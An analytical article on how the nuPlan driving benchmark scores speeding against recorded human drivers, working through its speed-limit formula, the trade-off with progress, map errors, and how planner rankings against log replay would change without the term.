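# Should driving benchmarks penalise speeding when human drivers routinely exceed the limit?

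## The question, and how driving planners are tested

A benchmark for automated driving is a fixed collection of traffic situations with a rule for scoring how a car handles them. Researchers use benchmarks mostly to compare planners, the software that chooses an automated car's path and speed once other software has located the road and other vehicles. Many benchmarks draw their situations from recordings of people driving, and some deduct points when the tested car exceeds the speed limit. People often drive slightly over the limit, so the recorded driving can lose points under the same rule.

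Suppose a person in a test car was recorded driving at 33 mph, in step with the traffic, on a street with a 30 mph limit. In a simulation of the same street and traffic, a planner drives at 30. Both otherwise drive the same way, keeping to their lane, braking gently and hitting nobody, but over 15 seconds the human gets about 20 metres further. The benchmark's designer has to decide whether the planner drove better because it obeyed the limit, or the human did by driving as others on that street do. Engineers who train planners on such recordings call the human driver the expert.

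### nuPlan and its drivers

nuPlan, a benchmark from the robotaxi developer Motional, illustrates the conflict. All its scenes come from human driving, but its score includes a speed-limit term that falls when the car exceeds the limit stored in the map. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,282 hours of driving, recorded by 31 identically equipped cars in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The drivers followed known routes from a set start to a set goal, for instance between hotels and casinos on the Las Vegas Strip. The team left out night driving and heavy rain because they would have degraded the automatic labelling of other road users.

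Motional told its drivers to use a natural driving style and to drive safely, and had them drive manually throughout. Most other datasets mix manual with automated driving, and a planner trained on the mixture might copy an automated system's less desirable behaviour. The reported instructions don't mention the speed limit, so drivers in a 30 mph zone could claim to have followed them whether they held 30 mph or kept pace with traffic at 33 mph.

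### From recording to simulation

For testing, researchers cut the recordings into short scenes. Each scene contains the human log (the recorded trajectory of the person driving the test car), the movements of everyone nearby, the state of the traffic lights and a detailed map. nuPlan has 73 types of scene, such as changing lane or following a car ahead, and its public planning competition used 14 of them. Each test lasts 15 seconds, according to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), which describes the simulator.

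In an open-loop test, the simulated car retraces the human log whatever the planner proposes, and the score measures how closely the proposals match what the human did next. If the planner proposes 30 mph where the human drove at 33, its trajectory ends about 11 metres short after eight seconds, which counts as error. In a closed-loop simulation, the planner's own actions determine where the car goes next. The planner outputs a series of positions and headings, a controller turns them into steering and acceleration that a real car could perform, and the cycle repeats ten times a second from the car's new position. nuPlan's speed-limit term is part of the closed-loop score.

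The two kinds of test can rank the same planners in opposite orders. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver, a neural network trained to match human trajectories, with a simple rule-driven planner that follows the centre of the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. On a scale from 0 to 1, UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop and the rule-driven planner 0.30. In closed loop with replayed traffic, the rule-driven planner scored 0.73 and UrbanDriver 0.68. The researchers attribute the reversal to drift, in which the network's own actions take it into situations absent from its training data. The result is therefore not evidence that human-like driving scores badly in itself, but it does mean that closeness to the recording is a poor guide to how well a planner will drive when it has control.

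Closed-loop testing also has a problem with the surrounding traffic. The other cars were recorded driving around a human, and in non-reactive simulation they repeat those movements whatever the planner does. Suppose another car followed the human at 33 mph on the 30 mph street, 15 metres behind. If a planner holds 30, the replayed car closes the gap at 1.3 metres a second and hits it from behind after about eleven seconds. *TreeIRL* (2025), which tested planners on more than 7,000 nuPlan scenes from Las Vegas, warns that these improbable rear collisions occur when the tested car is slightly slower than the human, and treats them as a sign of slow or unhuman driving more than of danger. nuPlan does not count being hit from behind against the tested car, so the slower planner escapes the heaviest penalty for a crash that a real driver behind it would have avoided.

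With reactive traffic, the other vehicles respond to the tested car. In nuPlan, each of them follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its target speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The follower in the example would slow to 30. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements, because their behaviour is hard to model. The formula accounts only for the vehicle in front, so at junctions these cars push ahead where a person would give way.

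Researchers can run the human log through the same simulator and score it as if a planner had produced it, which is called log replay. In *CaRL* (2025), for example, a controller steers the simulated car along the human's trajectory. Log replay scores the person and the planners on the same scale, but the score depends heavily on how the simulated traffic behaves. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced traffic cars controlled by a formula with ones controlled by a neural network trained on recordings. The score of the human logs on one test set rose from 75.86 to 94.25 out of 100, although the human driving was the same. Some of the rise may have occurred because only the cars that interact most with the tested car respond to it, while the rest repeat their recorded movements, which suit the human log. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes another learned traffic model, also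 trained on human driving. Such models presumably reproduce the recorded drivers' speeds along with the rest of their behaviour.

### Three uses of human driving

Benchmarks use human driving as a source of scenes, a standard for comparison and training data, and the 33 mph driver raises a different problem for each use.

When a benchmark uses a recording as a source of scenes, the recording sets how the simulated car starts and what surrounds it. The car may begin the test at 33 mph and have to slow down, among traffic moving at the speeds people really drove. The human driver's speed also affects which scenes the benchmark contains. One nuPlan scenario type, for example, consists of moments when the human was driving faster than 9 metres a second (about 20 mph) with little acceleration. Using the recording this way does not imply that the human's speed was right, because streets where others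 speed are a realistic place to test a car that obeys the limit.

The human log also serves as a yardstick in the score. nuPlan's progress term divides the distance the tested car covers by the distance the human covered, so the planner at 30 mph makes about 91 per cent of the progress of the human at 33 mph. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) calls a scoring rule log-coupled when its result depends on the human log as well as on how the tested car drove. The progress term is log-coupled by that definition, but the speed-limit term is not, because it needs only the car's speed and the map. The same score therefore compares the planner with both the human's speed and the 30 mph limit.

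Hajieghrary and colleagues measured how much log-coupled rules can affect a planner's score. They ran their own planner on 150 scenes from Waymo's recordings and compared it with log replay, which repeats the human's recorded driving. On 16 safety and traffic rules that ignore the log, the planner's average compliance was 0.04 percentage points below the human's, a negligible difference. On two rules that measure distance from the human's position, it was 10.1 points lower. Log replay scores 100 on those two by construction, so no planner could have scored higher. A difference in speed is enough to break such a rule. The stricter of the two allows a deviation of 2.4 metres at any moment, and a planner doing 30 mph where the human did 33 exceeds that within two seconds. The planner and the rules come from the same team, and nuPlan's closed-loop score has no rule of exactly this form, so the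 experiment shows that the effect can occur but doesn't estimate its size in nuPlan.

The choice of measure can reverse whether the planner or the human scores better on speed. *TreeIRL* reports speed-limit violations separately from the largest difference between the planner's speed and the human's. On the 30 mph street, the planner has no violation but a speed error of 9 per cent, while the human log has a violation and no error.

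The third use is imitation learning, in which engineers train a planner to reproduce recorded human driving. This is why Motional insisted on manual driving, and it means the planner also learns the human's speed. *Plan-R1* (2025) shows a scene in which the recorded driver broke the local limit and two planners trained only on human demonstrations did the same. A planner trained this way loses points for accurately copying a speeding driver if the test's score includes a speed-limit term.

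### Two standards, three questions

The legal norm conflicts here with typical behaviour. The legal norm is what the law requires, in this case driving at no more than the posted 30 mph. Typical behaviour is what most drivers do, whether or not the law allows it. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recorded traffic with formal versions of the rules and found that drivers often broke the speed limit.

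nuPlan's designers drew on both standards from the start. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021), in *nuPlan*, the original proposal, listed measures of traffic-rule violation beside measures of similarity to human driving. The traffic-rule list covered collisions, leaving the road, gaps to other vehicles and speed when passing them. The posted limit was missing from it, and "velocity error" meant the difference from the human's speed. By 2024 the closed-loop score had a speed-limit term and no term for matching the human's speed. Karnchanachari and colleagues write that they chose their thresholds with both legal requirements and natural human driving in mind, a policy that works until the two disagree.

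Which standard should prevail depends on the question. What a car should do on the 30 mph street is a matter of safety, law and ethics, and the question would arise even without benchmarks. What a benchmark should measure is a matter of information, since a test can record by how much and for how long a car exceeded the limit without implying that the excess was bad. What a ranking should reward is a further choice about how to combine several measurements into one order of merit, which developers will then try to move up. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who thinks an automated car should keep pace with traffic at 33 mph may still want benchmarks to report the excess, while a person who believes it must never pass 30 may object to a ranking in which a small excess outweighs clumsy driving.

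One way to check a driving measure is to ask people who drove better, though their answers are not conclusive. For *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched recordings for human driving that scored badly on a set of seven automatic rules, then asked annotators whether the behaviour was reasonable in context. The annotators labelled only 15.3 per cent of 33,577 two-second clips as failures, so a low score on these rules is weak evidence that a person drove badly. The rules cover matters such as lane keeping, comfort and progress, but not the speed limit, so the finding does not apply directly to speeding. People also disagree with one another. In a dataset used by *ScenicRules* (2026), annotators chose the better of two trajectories, and the median annotator agreed with the group's overall preference only about 84 per cent of the time.

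Changing which rules count towards the score can change a ranking, even when the driving and the measurements stay the same. When Hajieghrary and colleagues averaged all 25 of their rules, their planner scored worse than log replay in 44 scenes and better in 32. When they counted only the 16 safety and traffic rules that don't depend on the log, it scored worse in 30 and better in 34.

Caesar and colleagues left this choice open in 2021 and invited other researchers to help make it. They named three candidates for nuPlan's main score: a weighted sum of all the measures, a weighted sum that counts only violations above some threshold, and a hierarchy in which some measures take precedence over others. The three would treat the two drivers on the 30 mph street differently. Under a plain weighted sum, the extra 3 mph lowers the human's score, though the extra distance may make up for it. A threshold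 of 5 mph would act as a tolerance, an excess that goes unpenalised, so the human would lose no points for speeding. In a hierarchy that places the speed limit above progress, the planner ranks higher however small the human's excess.

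## How nuPlan turns speeding into a lower score

By its 2023 competition, nuPlan used a mixture of the scoring methods that Caesar and colleagues had proposed. Serious failures, such as hitting a pedestrian, reduce the score for the whole scene to zero. Speeding only lowers one of four sub-scores that nuPlan averages, so a speeding car loses only part of its score. nuPlan's developer documentation (2023) gives the formulas and thresholds.

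### The speed-limit term

nuPlan's software scores a car's speed against the limit stored in the map for the lane the car is in. At a junction, the car follows a lane connector, a path joining a lane that enters the junction to one that leaves it, and the software uses the higher of those two lanes' limits. A car turning from a 35 mph road into a 25 mph street can therefore drive at 35 mph without a speeding penalty until it leaves the connector.

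The software then compares the car's speed with the limit at every frame of the simulation, ten times a second. Any speed above the limit counts as an excess. A speed at or below it counts as zero, so driving slowly later in the scene doesn't cancel an earlier excess. The excess, added up over time, goes into this formula:

speed-limit sub-score = max(0, 1 − V ÷ (2.23 m/s × T))

V is the summed excess and T is the length of the scene in seconds. V is a speed multiplied by a time, so it measures the extra distance the car covered by exceeding the limit. In a 15-second scene, the sub-score falls steadily from 1 to 0 as V rises from zero to 33.5 metres. On the 30 mph street from the earlier example, the human driving at 33 mph covers 20.1 extra metres, so the sub-score is 1 − 20.1 ÷ 33.5, or 0.40.

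V divided by T is the average excess over the whole scene, and 2.23 m/s is about 5 mph, so a car loses a fifth of the sub-score for every 1 mph of average excess. A constant excess of 2.23 m/s scores zero. nuPlan deducts for any smaller excess too, although the documentation calls 2.23 m/s the "maximum acceptable over-speeding threshold", which could be mistaken for a 5 mph tolerance.

Without a tolerance, even a planner that averages exactly the 30 mph limit loses a little of its score if its speed varies. If its speed swings smoothly between 29 and 31 mph, the average excess is about 0.3 mph, because time below the limit does not offset time above it, and the sub-score is 0.94. A planner can avoid this loss by aiming slightly under the limit.

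Other researchers describe the term in compatible ways, though not always exactly. *V-Max* (2025), a separate framework for training planners by trial and error, gives the same formula as a sum over time steps. *ASSCG* (2026) describes an average violation per frame. Karnchanachari and colleagues write only that the sub-score is 1 without violations and approaches 0 as the violation grows, and *Driving is a Game* describes it similarly. Both descriptions would also fit a curve that never reaches zero, but the documented formula reaches zero at an average excess of 5 mph and stays there.

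### From four sub-scores to one score

nuPlan combines the sub-scores for each scene as follows:

scene score = multipliers × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) ÷ 16

nuPlan multiplies the weighted average by the results of four checks. The car scores zero for the scene if it causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, strays more than 0.3 metres outside the drivable area, moves more than 6 metres against the traffic within a second, or covers less than a fifth of the human's distance. Hitting a single object such as a traffic cone halves the score, as does moving between 2 and 6 metres against the traffic. A car that passes every check keeps its weighted average as its score.

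The weights in that average add up to 16, so the speed limit accounts for a quarter of it. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if everyone kept their present speed and heading. The car passes if this time always stays above 0.95 seconds, and fails otherwise. Comfort is also pass-or-fail, with limits on acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).

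nuPlan's developers derived the comfort limits from recordings of expert drivers. A car may accelerate at up to 2.40 m/s² and brake at up to 4.05 m/s² without losing anything, because people drive that way. The same score thus judges braking by typical behaviour and speed by the legal norm. Most of the other rules also leave some room before a deduction begins, such as the 0.3 metres at the edge of the road, which allows for the software's slight overestimate of the car's size.

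Karnchanachari and colleagues chose the speed limit's weight of 4 by judgement alone. They tuned the scoring by hand for their dataset and simulator, and they call it an initial proposal that reflects the natural importance of each measure.

Published descriptions of how nuPlan combines its metrics disagree about driving direction. A table in nuPlan's documentation includes it in the weighted average, with a weight of 5, but the accompanying text uses it as a multiplier that can halve the score or reduce it to zero. Karnchanachari and colleagues also list it as a multiplier. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) does the same, and gives the speed limit a weight of 4. The table is therefore probably wrong. If it were right, the weights would total 21 and the speed limit would count for 19 per cent of the average instead of 25.

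The other disagreement is about whether to divide by 16. The equation in Karnchanachari and colleagues omits the division, so a flawless scene would score 16, but their text describes an average and their results lie between 0 and 1. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, includes the division in its equation, which is evidently how nuPlan is meant to work.

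The table below applies the formulas to a 15-second scene in which the car passes every check and gets a perfect sub-score for everything except speed.

| Speed above the limit | Average excess | Speed-limit sub-score | Scene score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph throughout | 2 mph | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 mph throughout | 3 mph | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 5 mph for 5 seconds | 1.7 mph | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 10 mph for 3 seconds | 2 mph | 0.60 | 0.90 |
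| 5 mph throughout | 5 mph | 0 | 0.75 |
| 20 mph throughout | 20 mph | 0 | 0.75 |

Duration and severity are interchangeable in this system. Three seconds at 10 mph over the limit lower the score as much as a whole scene at 2 mph over, though few people would regard them as the same offence. The penalty also rises quickly to a maximum. A driver who stays 3 mph over the limit for the whole scene receives 60 per cent of the maximum penalty, and one who stays 5 mph over receives all of it, the same as one who stays 20 mph over.

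Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study flat regions of this kind, where driving changes but the score does not, in *When the Score Becomes the Target*. To test nuPlan's comfort check, they compared the planner from *Plan-R1* before and after training that rewarded good driving scores. With replayed traffic, the average peak in forward jerk was 0.136 m/s³ higher after training, but the comfort sub-score showed no clear change because most of the motion stayed within the comfort limits. The speed-limit term registers every small difference in speeding up to 5 mph over the limit, but has the same weakness above that.

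nuPlan's results viewer, nuBoard, still shows the number of violations and their minimum, maximum and mean size, so a researcher can tell 5 mph over from 20. But the ranking depends only on the average of the scene scores. Most scenes contain much less speeding than the examples. Dauner and colleagues report that the human drivers' speed-limit sub-score averaged 97 out of 100 in log replay on one set of 1,118 scenes. At that average, at most about one scene in twenty can have a loss as large as the 33 mph driver's.

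### Speed against progress

A planner that keeps to the limit when the human exceeded it also loses points, because it makes less progress than the human did. The progress term has a maximum of 1, so going faster raises it only until the planner has covered as much ground as the human. Speeding therefore improves the overall score only if the gain in progress is larger than the speeding penalty.

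On the 30 mph street, a planner that copies the human's 33 mph gets full marks for progress. Its speed-limit sub-score drops by 0.60, which lowers the scene score by 0.60 × 4/16, or 0.15. A planner that holds 30 mph has a perfect speed-limit sub-score and makes 30/33 of the human's progress. Its progress sub-score is about 0.09 lower, which lowers the scene score by 0.09 × 5/16, or about 0.03. If everything else is perfect, the planner that obeys the limit scores 0.97 and the one that copies the human scores 0.85.

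The same comparison works for any speed. Let h be the human's speed and e the excess over the limit, both in mph, with e no greater than 5:

cost of copying the human = 4/16 × e/5 = e/20

cost of keeping to the limit = 5/16 × e/h

The excess is a factor in both score losses, so its size doesn't affect which is smaller. Keeping to the limit loses less whenever h is above 6.25 mph, which covers practically all driving on public roads. The advantage also grows with speed. If the human drives 3 mph over the limit, copying the human always loses 0.15, while keeping to the limit loses about 0.03 on a 25 mph street and 0.01 on a 65 mph highway.

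When the human drives more than 5 mph over the limit, a planner that copies the human's speed loses 0.25 from its score, however much faster the human goes. A planner that obeys the limit would lose that much only if the human drove at five times the limit, which is 150 mph on this street.

Between 30 and 33 mph, each extra mile per hour lowers the score by 0.05 through the speed-limit term and raises it by less than 0.01 through progress, so the best speed is exactly 30. For the same reason, a planner that has lost time at the start of a scene can't improve its score by speeding to catch up.

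When the human driver was far over the limit, a planner that is already speeding can raise its score by going faster, although obeying the limit still scores best. If the human drove at 40 mph on the 30 mph street, a planner at 30 mph scores 0.92, one at 35 mph scores 0.71 and one at 40 mph scores 0.75.

The calculation assumes a constant speed. In a scene with stops, h becomes the human's average speed, and 6.25 mph corresponds to about 42 metres in 15 seconds. If the human covered less than that, a metre of progress could raise the score more than a metre of speeding lowers it. But such a scene is mostly waiting or crawling, and a car rarely has room to exceed a 30 mph limit. From rest, at the highest acceleration the comfort rule permits, it would need about 37 metres to reach the limit.

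Modest changes to the formula wouldn't alter the outcome. Copying the driver at 33 mph would become the better choice only if nuPlan cut the weight of the speed-limit term from 4 to below 0.8, or raised the 5 mph threshold to more than 26 mph. The uncertainty over driving direction makes no difference either, because a larger total weight shrinks both score losses in the same proportion.

This also means that no car can score a perfect 1 in a scene where the human was speeding throughout, since it would have to break the limit to match the human's distance. Dauner and colleagues conclude that an optimal score is practically impossible because the human drivers speed so often. They built a planner around this scoring system, and an early version won the 2023 competition. The planner considers five target speeds, from a fifth of the limit up to the limit itself. It rates its candidate trajectories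 using nuPlan's weights but leaves out the speed-limit term, because no candidate is designed to break the limit.

### Where the measurement can fail

These scores depend on the speed limit stored in the map, and an error there affects humans and planners differently. The human driver followed the street signs, while a planner in nuPlan receives the same map that the scoring software uses. If the map stores 25 mph for a street whose signs allow 30, a human driving at 30 counts as 5 mph over the limit and scores 0.75. A planner that follows the map drives at 25, loses only some progress and scores 0.95. If the map stores 35 instead, a planner can break the real limit by 5 mph and still get the full speed score.

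Such errors are plausible, but their number in nuPlan is uncertain. People annotated the maps by hand. Karnchanachari and colleagues checked their automatic labels for road users and traffic lights against human ones, but report no similar check of the speed limits. Errors wouldn't necessarily average out over many scenes, because the cars kept returning to the same places, especially the pick-up areas in Las Vegas. Large commercial maps have the same problem. Google warns developers on its *speed limits* page that its data may be estimated, inaccurate, incomplete or outdated.

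Some lanes may have no stored limit, and the documentation has no rule for scoring a car in such a lane. Dauner and colleagues gave their planners fallback speeds to use when the limit is unavailable, setting 10 m/s (22 mph) for a simple rule-driven planner and 15 m/s (34 mph) for the one they developed. The gap of 5 m/s (11 mph) suggests that choosing a fallback involves a lot of guesswork.

The software must also assign the car to the right lane. The documentation refers to the lane the car is associated with, but doesn't explain how this works when the car straddles two lanes. Neighbouring lanes usually have the same limit, so the risk of applying the wrong limit is greatest where a fast road runs beside a slow one, for example at an exit. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* illustrates the difficulty using maps from Waymo. It gives each vehicle the limit of a nearby centre line,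 but has to search over a large distance because some lanes have no line. In the scene it shows, every vehicle still receives the correct limit.

Even with the right lane, the limit can change abruptly from one frame to the next. A driver leaving a 45 mph zone might start braking only where the map's limit drops to 30. Slowing down at a moderate 2 m/s² takes a little over three seconds, during which the car travels 11 metres further than it would at 30 mph. That lowers the scene score by 0.08, about as much as driving 5 mph over the limit for a third of the scene. A driver who brakes in advance avoids the loss, provided the map places the boundary at the sign. At junctions, the rule for lane connectors helps the driver by postponing the lower limit until after the turn.

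Temporary limits seem to be missing from the measurement. nuPlan's database records construction-zone signs as objects, like cones and barriers, and has no field for a limit that applies only during roadworks. These signs are not especially rare. The recordings contain more than 100,000 tracks of them, though a sign can produce a new track each time a car passes. If roadworks reduce a 45 mph limit to 30 and the human keeps driving at 45, the human log gets full marks for speed and progress, while a planner that obeys the sign covers two thirds of the distance and loses 0.10 of the scene score. The benchmark therefore rewards speeding in that scene. Limits that vary with the time of day or the traffic would cause the same problem if the map stores only one value. Google likewise returns only the default limit for roads where the limit varies.

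Finally, the speed-limit sub-score from a single 15-second scene is a poor measure of how a driver or planner usually behaves. The formula divides by the length of the scene, so overtaking at 5 mph above the limit for five seconds lowers the sub-score by 0.08 in a 15-second scene but would lower it by only 0.02 in a one-minute drive. Whether a scene includes the overtaking at all depends on where the researchers cut the recording. A planner also starts at the human driver's speed, which may already be above the limit, but this has little effect. If it starts at 33 mph and slows gently to a 30 mph limit, at 1 m/s², it needs just over a second and loses less than 0.01. These effects are small or random enough to matter little in an average over a thousand scenes.

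## How recorded human driving ranks against planners

Researchers usually compare planners on Val14, a set of about 1,100 nuPlan scenes of the 14 types used in the public competition. With non-reactive traffic, log replay scores between 93 and 94 out of 100 on this set, higher than most planners. The overall scores in the table come from *Plan-R1*, except those for the planner CaRL, which come from the *CaRL* paper.

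| Driver or planner | Non-reactive traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-R1 with post-processing | 94.72 | 93.54 |
| Diffusion Planner with post-processing | 94.26 | 92.90 |
| Log replay | 93.53 | 80.32 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.80 |
| Plan-R1 | 88.98 | 87.69 |

PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that Dauner and colleagues published in 2023, and the others date from 2025. Diffusion Planner learned from recordings, CaRL by trial and error in simulation, and Plan-R1 by both methods. Post-processing means that a rule-based program revises the network's trajectory before the car follows it. Without post-processing, no neural network in the table beats the human log in non-reactive traffic. The human's lead is larger on Test14-hard, a set of harder scenes, where the human log scores 85.96 and the best planner listed in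 *Plan-R1* scores 80.08.

Overall scores don't show how well each planner kept to the speed limit. For that, the fullest comparison is slightly older. Xin, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *PlanScope*, list the sub-scores of log replay beside those of their own planner and several earlier ones. These are some of their results with non-reactive traffic:

| Driver or planner | Speed limit | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Overall |
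|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 96.47 | 94.40 | 98.99 | 99.27 | 93.68 |
| PlanScope with post-processing | 98.22 | 94.86 | 93.09 | 93.85 | 93.59 |
| PLUTO with post-processing | 98.20 | 94.04 | 93.65 | 91.93 | 93.21 |
| PlanScope | 98.04 | 93.85 | 89.54 | 97.25 | 91.32 |
| GameFormer | 98.67 | 86.77 | 89.04 | 93.39 | 82.95 |
| UrbanDriver | 91.58 | 80.28 | 80.83 | 100.00 | 67.72 |

The human drivers have nearly the worst score for keeping to the speed limit and the best for progress. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *LHPF*, found the same pattern when comparing nine planners with the human log on the same scenes. Eight planners kept to the limit better than the human log, led by PDM-Closed with a score of 99.83, and only UrbanDriver did worse. All nine made less progress than the human drivers.

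Papers report slightly different totals for log replay on the same recordings, partly because they include different numbers of scenes. Wang and colleagues left out scenes in which the reactive simulation failed to start, leaving 1,090. Xin and colleagues used the same number, while *CaRL* covers all 1,118 and reports 93.5 for log replay. The 28 additional scenes would fully explain the difference in totals if log replay averaged about 87 on them.

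The replay method may also matter. In *CaRL*, a controller steers the replayed car and may miss the human's trajectory slightly, whereas Xin and colleagues describe a straightforward replay. Both methods have some error, since the human's progress, measured against the distance the human drove, is 99 instead of 100 in both papers.

### What speeding costs the human log

Log replay of human driving falls 6.32 points short of a perfect score in Xin and colleagues' results. The speed-limit sub-score is 3.53 points short and counts for 4/16 of nuPlan's weighted average, so speeding accounts for about 0.88 points, or 14 per cent of the loss. Time to collision accounts for about 1.75 points, progress for 0.32 and comfort for 0.09.

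The remaining 3.28 points were lost in scenes that failed one of the checks that reduce the whole score. Log replay scores 98.76 for avoiding collisions, 98.07 for staying on the road and 99.13 for driving in the right direction. These shortfalls from 100 add up to 4.04 points, more than 3.28, because some scenes have more than one fault. A car that hits something has usually also failed on time to collision, but the scene can lose those points only once. For the same reason, 0.88 slightly overestimates the points lost to speeding, which can't lower a score that is already zero.

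The speed-limit sub-score also indicates how much the drivers were speeding. It falls by a fifth for every 1 mph of average excess, so a shortfall of 3.53 per cent corresponds to an average excess of 0.18 mph across all scenes, or about 1.2 extra metres in 15 seconds. The true average is higher if some drivers exceeded the limit by more than 5 mph, because the sub-score stops falling there.

Most scenes probably contain no speeding. *Plan-R1* reports it in over 10 per cent of nuPlan's training scenes. If it also occurs in a tenth of the Val14 scenes, the average excess in those scenes is about 1.8 mph, which lowers each one's score by about 9 points. That is noticeable in a single scene, but the penalty has little effect on the overall ranking.

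### Would the ranking change without the speed-limit term?

An exact answer would need the scores for every scene, but the published averages allow an estimate. The calculation below multiplies the weighted average of each planner's mean sub-scores by a constant that accounts for the points lost through failed checks. The constant is chosen so that the result equals the reported total. For log replay, the weighted average is 96.96 and the constant is 0.966. The estimate assumes that speeding is as common in scenes that fail a check as in scenes that pass.

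A benchmark could stop penalising speeding by giving every planner full marks on the speed-limit term, which leaves the other weights alone. It could instead delete the term and divide by 12 rather than 16, which makes the other sub-scores count for more.

| Driver or planner | Reported score | Full marks for speed | Term deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 93.7 | 94.5 | 93.8 |
| PlanScope with post-processing | 93.6 | 94.0 | 92.5 |
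| PLUTO with post-processing | 93.2 | 93.7 | 92.1 |

Neither change would alter the order of the 16 entries in Xin and colleagues' comparison. Most planners have similar speed scores. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, every planner except UrbanDriver scores between 97.3 and 99.8 for speed, a range worth only about 0.6 points overall. But the human log's lead over PlanScope would grow from 0.1 points to 0.5 or 1.3, depending on the change.

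The two planners that beat the human log in 2025 are harder to assess, because *Plan-R1* reports no speed-limit sub-scores for the versions with post-processing. If the human log and both planners received full marks for speed, the human log would rise from 93.53 to about 94.4. Plan-R1 would stay ahead, since it already scores 94.72 and its score could not fall. Diffusion Planner, at 94.26, would fall behind only if its current speed-limit sub-score is above about 99.5.

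Deleting the speed-limit term could have a larger effect. PlanScope and PLUTO would each lose about 1.1 points. If the two leaders lost as much, Diffusion Planner would drop below the human log and Plan-R1 would be roughly level with it. The human would benefit mainly because progress would count for 5/12 of the average instead of 5/16. The term has little influence on which planner ranks highest, but it may determine whether the best planners rank above the human.

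### Why log replay loses 12 points in reactive traffic

The human log's score drops to about 80 when the other cars respond to the tested car, and speeding has almost nothing to do with the drop. In Wang and colleagues' results, the human's marks for speed, progress, comfort, direction and staying on the road are identical whether or not the other cars respond. The mark for avoiding collisions falls from 98.76 to 86.38, and the overall score falls by the same 12.4 points, from 93.68 to 81.24.

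The collisions occur because the replayed car can't adjust when the other cars react to traffic and move differently than they did in the recording. Suppose the car in front of the human pulled away promptly when a light turned green, and the human followed close behind. In reactive simulation, a formula controls the car in front, which may pull away more slowly. The replayed car still moves when the human did and runs into it, whereas a real driver would have waited.

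Speeding could lower the human log's score indirectly, for instance if the replayed car, travelling at 33 mph, caught up with a simulated car doing 30. But when Peng and colleagues made the simulated traffic more realistic, the human log's score rose sharply, although the human's speed was the same.

Planners that respond to the traffic around them lose far fewer points. PDM-Closed drops by only 0.7 points in *Plan-R1*'s results, although it may have an advantage because it extends the formula that controls the simulated traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that planners built on that formula may benefit unfairly from the shared assumptions.

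Reactive scores are therefore a poor basis for claims that a planner drives better than people. Wang and colleagues describe LHPF as the first purely learning-based planner to outperform the human expert. In reactive traffic, it scored 81.25 against 81.24 for log replay. With full marks for speed, the human log would lead by about 0.4 points, so the speed-limit term decides the order here. But the replayed human driver cannot brake in response to the simulated traffic. In non-reactive traffic, where that handicap is absent, LHPF scored 88.81 and the human log 93.68.

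### The advantage of being the yardstick

Non-reactive traffic favours the human log because the other cars move as they did around the human driver. Log-coupled scoring rules, which depend on the human recording, favour it too. Hajieghrary and colleagues call all other rules log-independent because using a different human recording would not change the scores.

Their evaluator has 25 rules and gives each a compliance score:

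compliance = 100 × (1 − time steps in violation ÷ all time steps)

The two log-coupled rules count a violation whenever the car is further than a set distance from where the human was at that moment. Log replay always scores 100 for compliance with these rules because it puts the car exactly where the human was at every step.

A planner's total shortfall against log replay therefore has two parts: the points lost on log-coupled rules, which Hajieghrary and colleagues call the imitation premium, and the difference on all the other rules. A planner can drive better than the human and still rank lower if the premium is larger than its advantage on the other rules. They illustrate this with two cars on an empty two-lane road. One repeats the human's drive exactly, and the other makes the same movements in the next lane. The two cars score equally on every log-independent rule, but the second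 loses points on a log-coupled rule.

In their 150 Waymo scenes, their own planner's average over all 25 rules was 1.04 points below the human's, and the two log-coupled rules caused 78 per cent of that gap. They also tested two other planners, which differed far more from the human log on these rules than on the 16 safety and traffic rules that ignore it:

| Planner | Difference on log-coupled rules | Difference on safety and traffic rules |
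|---|---|---|
| Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner | −10.1 | −0.04 |
| Version of PDM-Closed | −32.1 | −2.2 |
| Simple route follower | −67.0 | −1.9 |

The effect persists when the allowed distance changes. The team varied the threshold for one of the two rules from 1 to 6 metres, and their planner still lost between 8 and 26 points. Their choice of complex scenes doesn't explain the effect either, since the loss on log-coupled rules rose to 16.7 points in 50 scenes picked at random. Their planner uses the human log as a weak guide, so a planner without it would probably lose more.

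The closed-loop score in nuPlan measures progress against the distance the human drove, as Wang and colleagues describe. Hajieghrary and colleagues treat progress as a measure along the route and so conclude that the score contains no log-coupled rule, but the progress rule is log-coupled by their own definition.

The progress term favours the human log less than the rules in the proof do, because a planner can match the human's progress score by covering the same distance on a different path. It still affects the overall score more than the speeding penalty does. In *CaRL*, the planner scores 94.4 for progress and the human log 99.0, which puts the human log 1.4 points ahead overall, while speeding lowers its score by only about 0.9 points. Part of the 1.4-point difference is an unfair advantage that arises because the human sets the standard for progress, but some planners really are too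 hesitant.

### When the human keeps the limit better

The speed-limit rule in the Waymo experiment does not depend on the human log, so the log has no built-in advantage on it. The human log still kept to the limit more often than Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner, 99.50 per cent of the time against 97.25 per cent, which is the reverse of the nuPlan result. In an 18.7-second scene, the human would speed for about a tenth of a second and the planner for about half a second.

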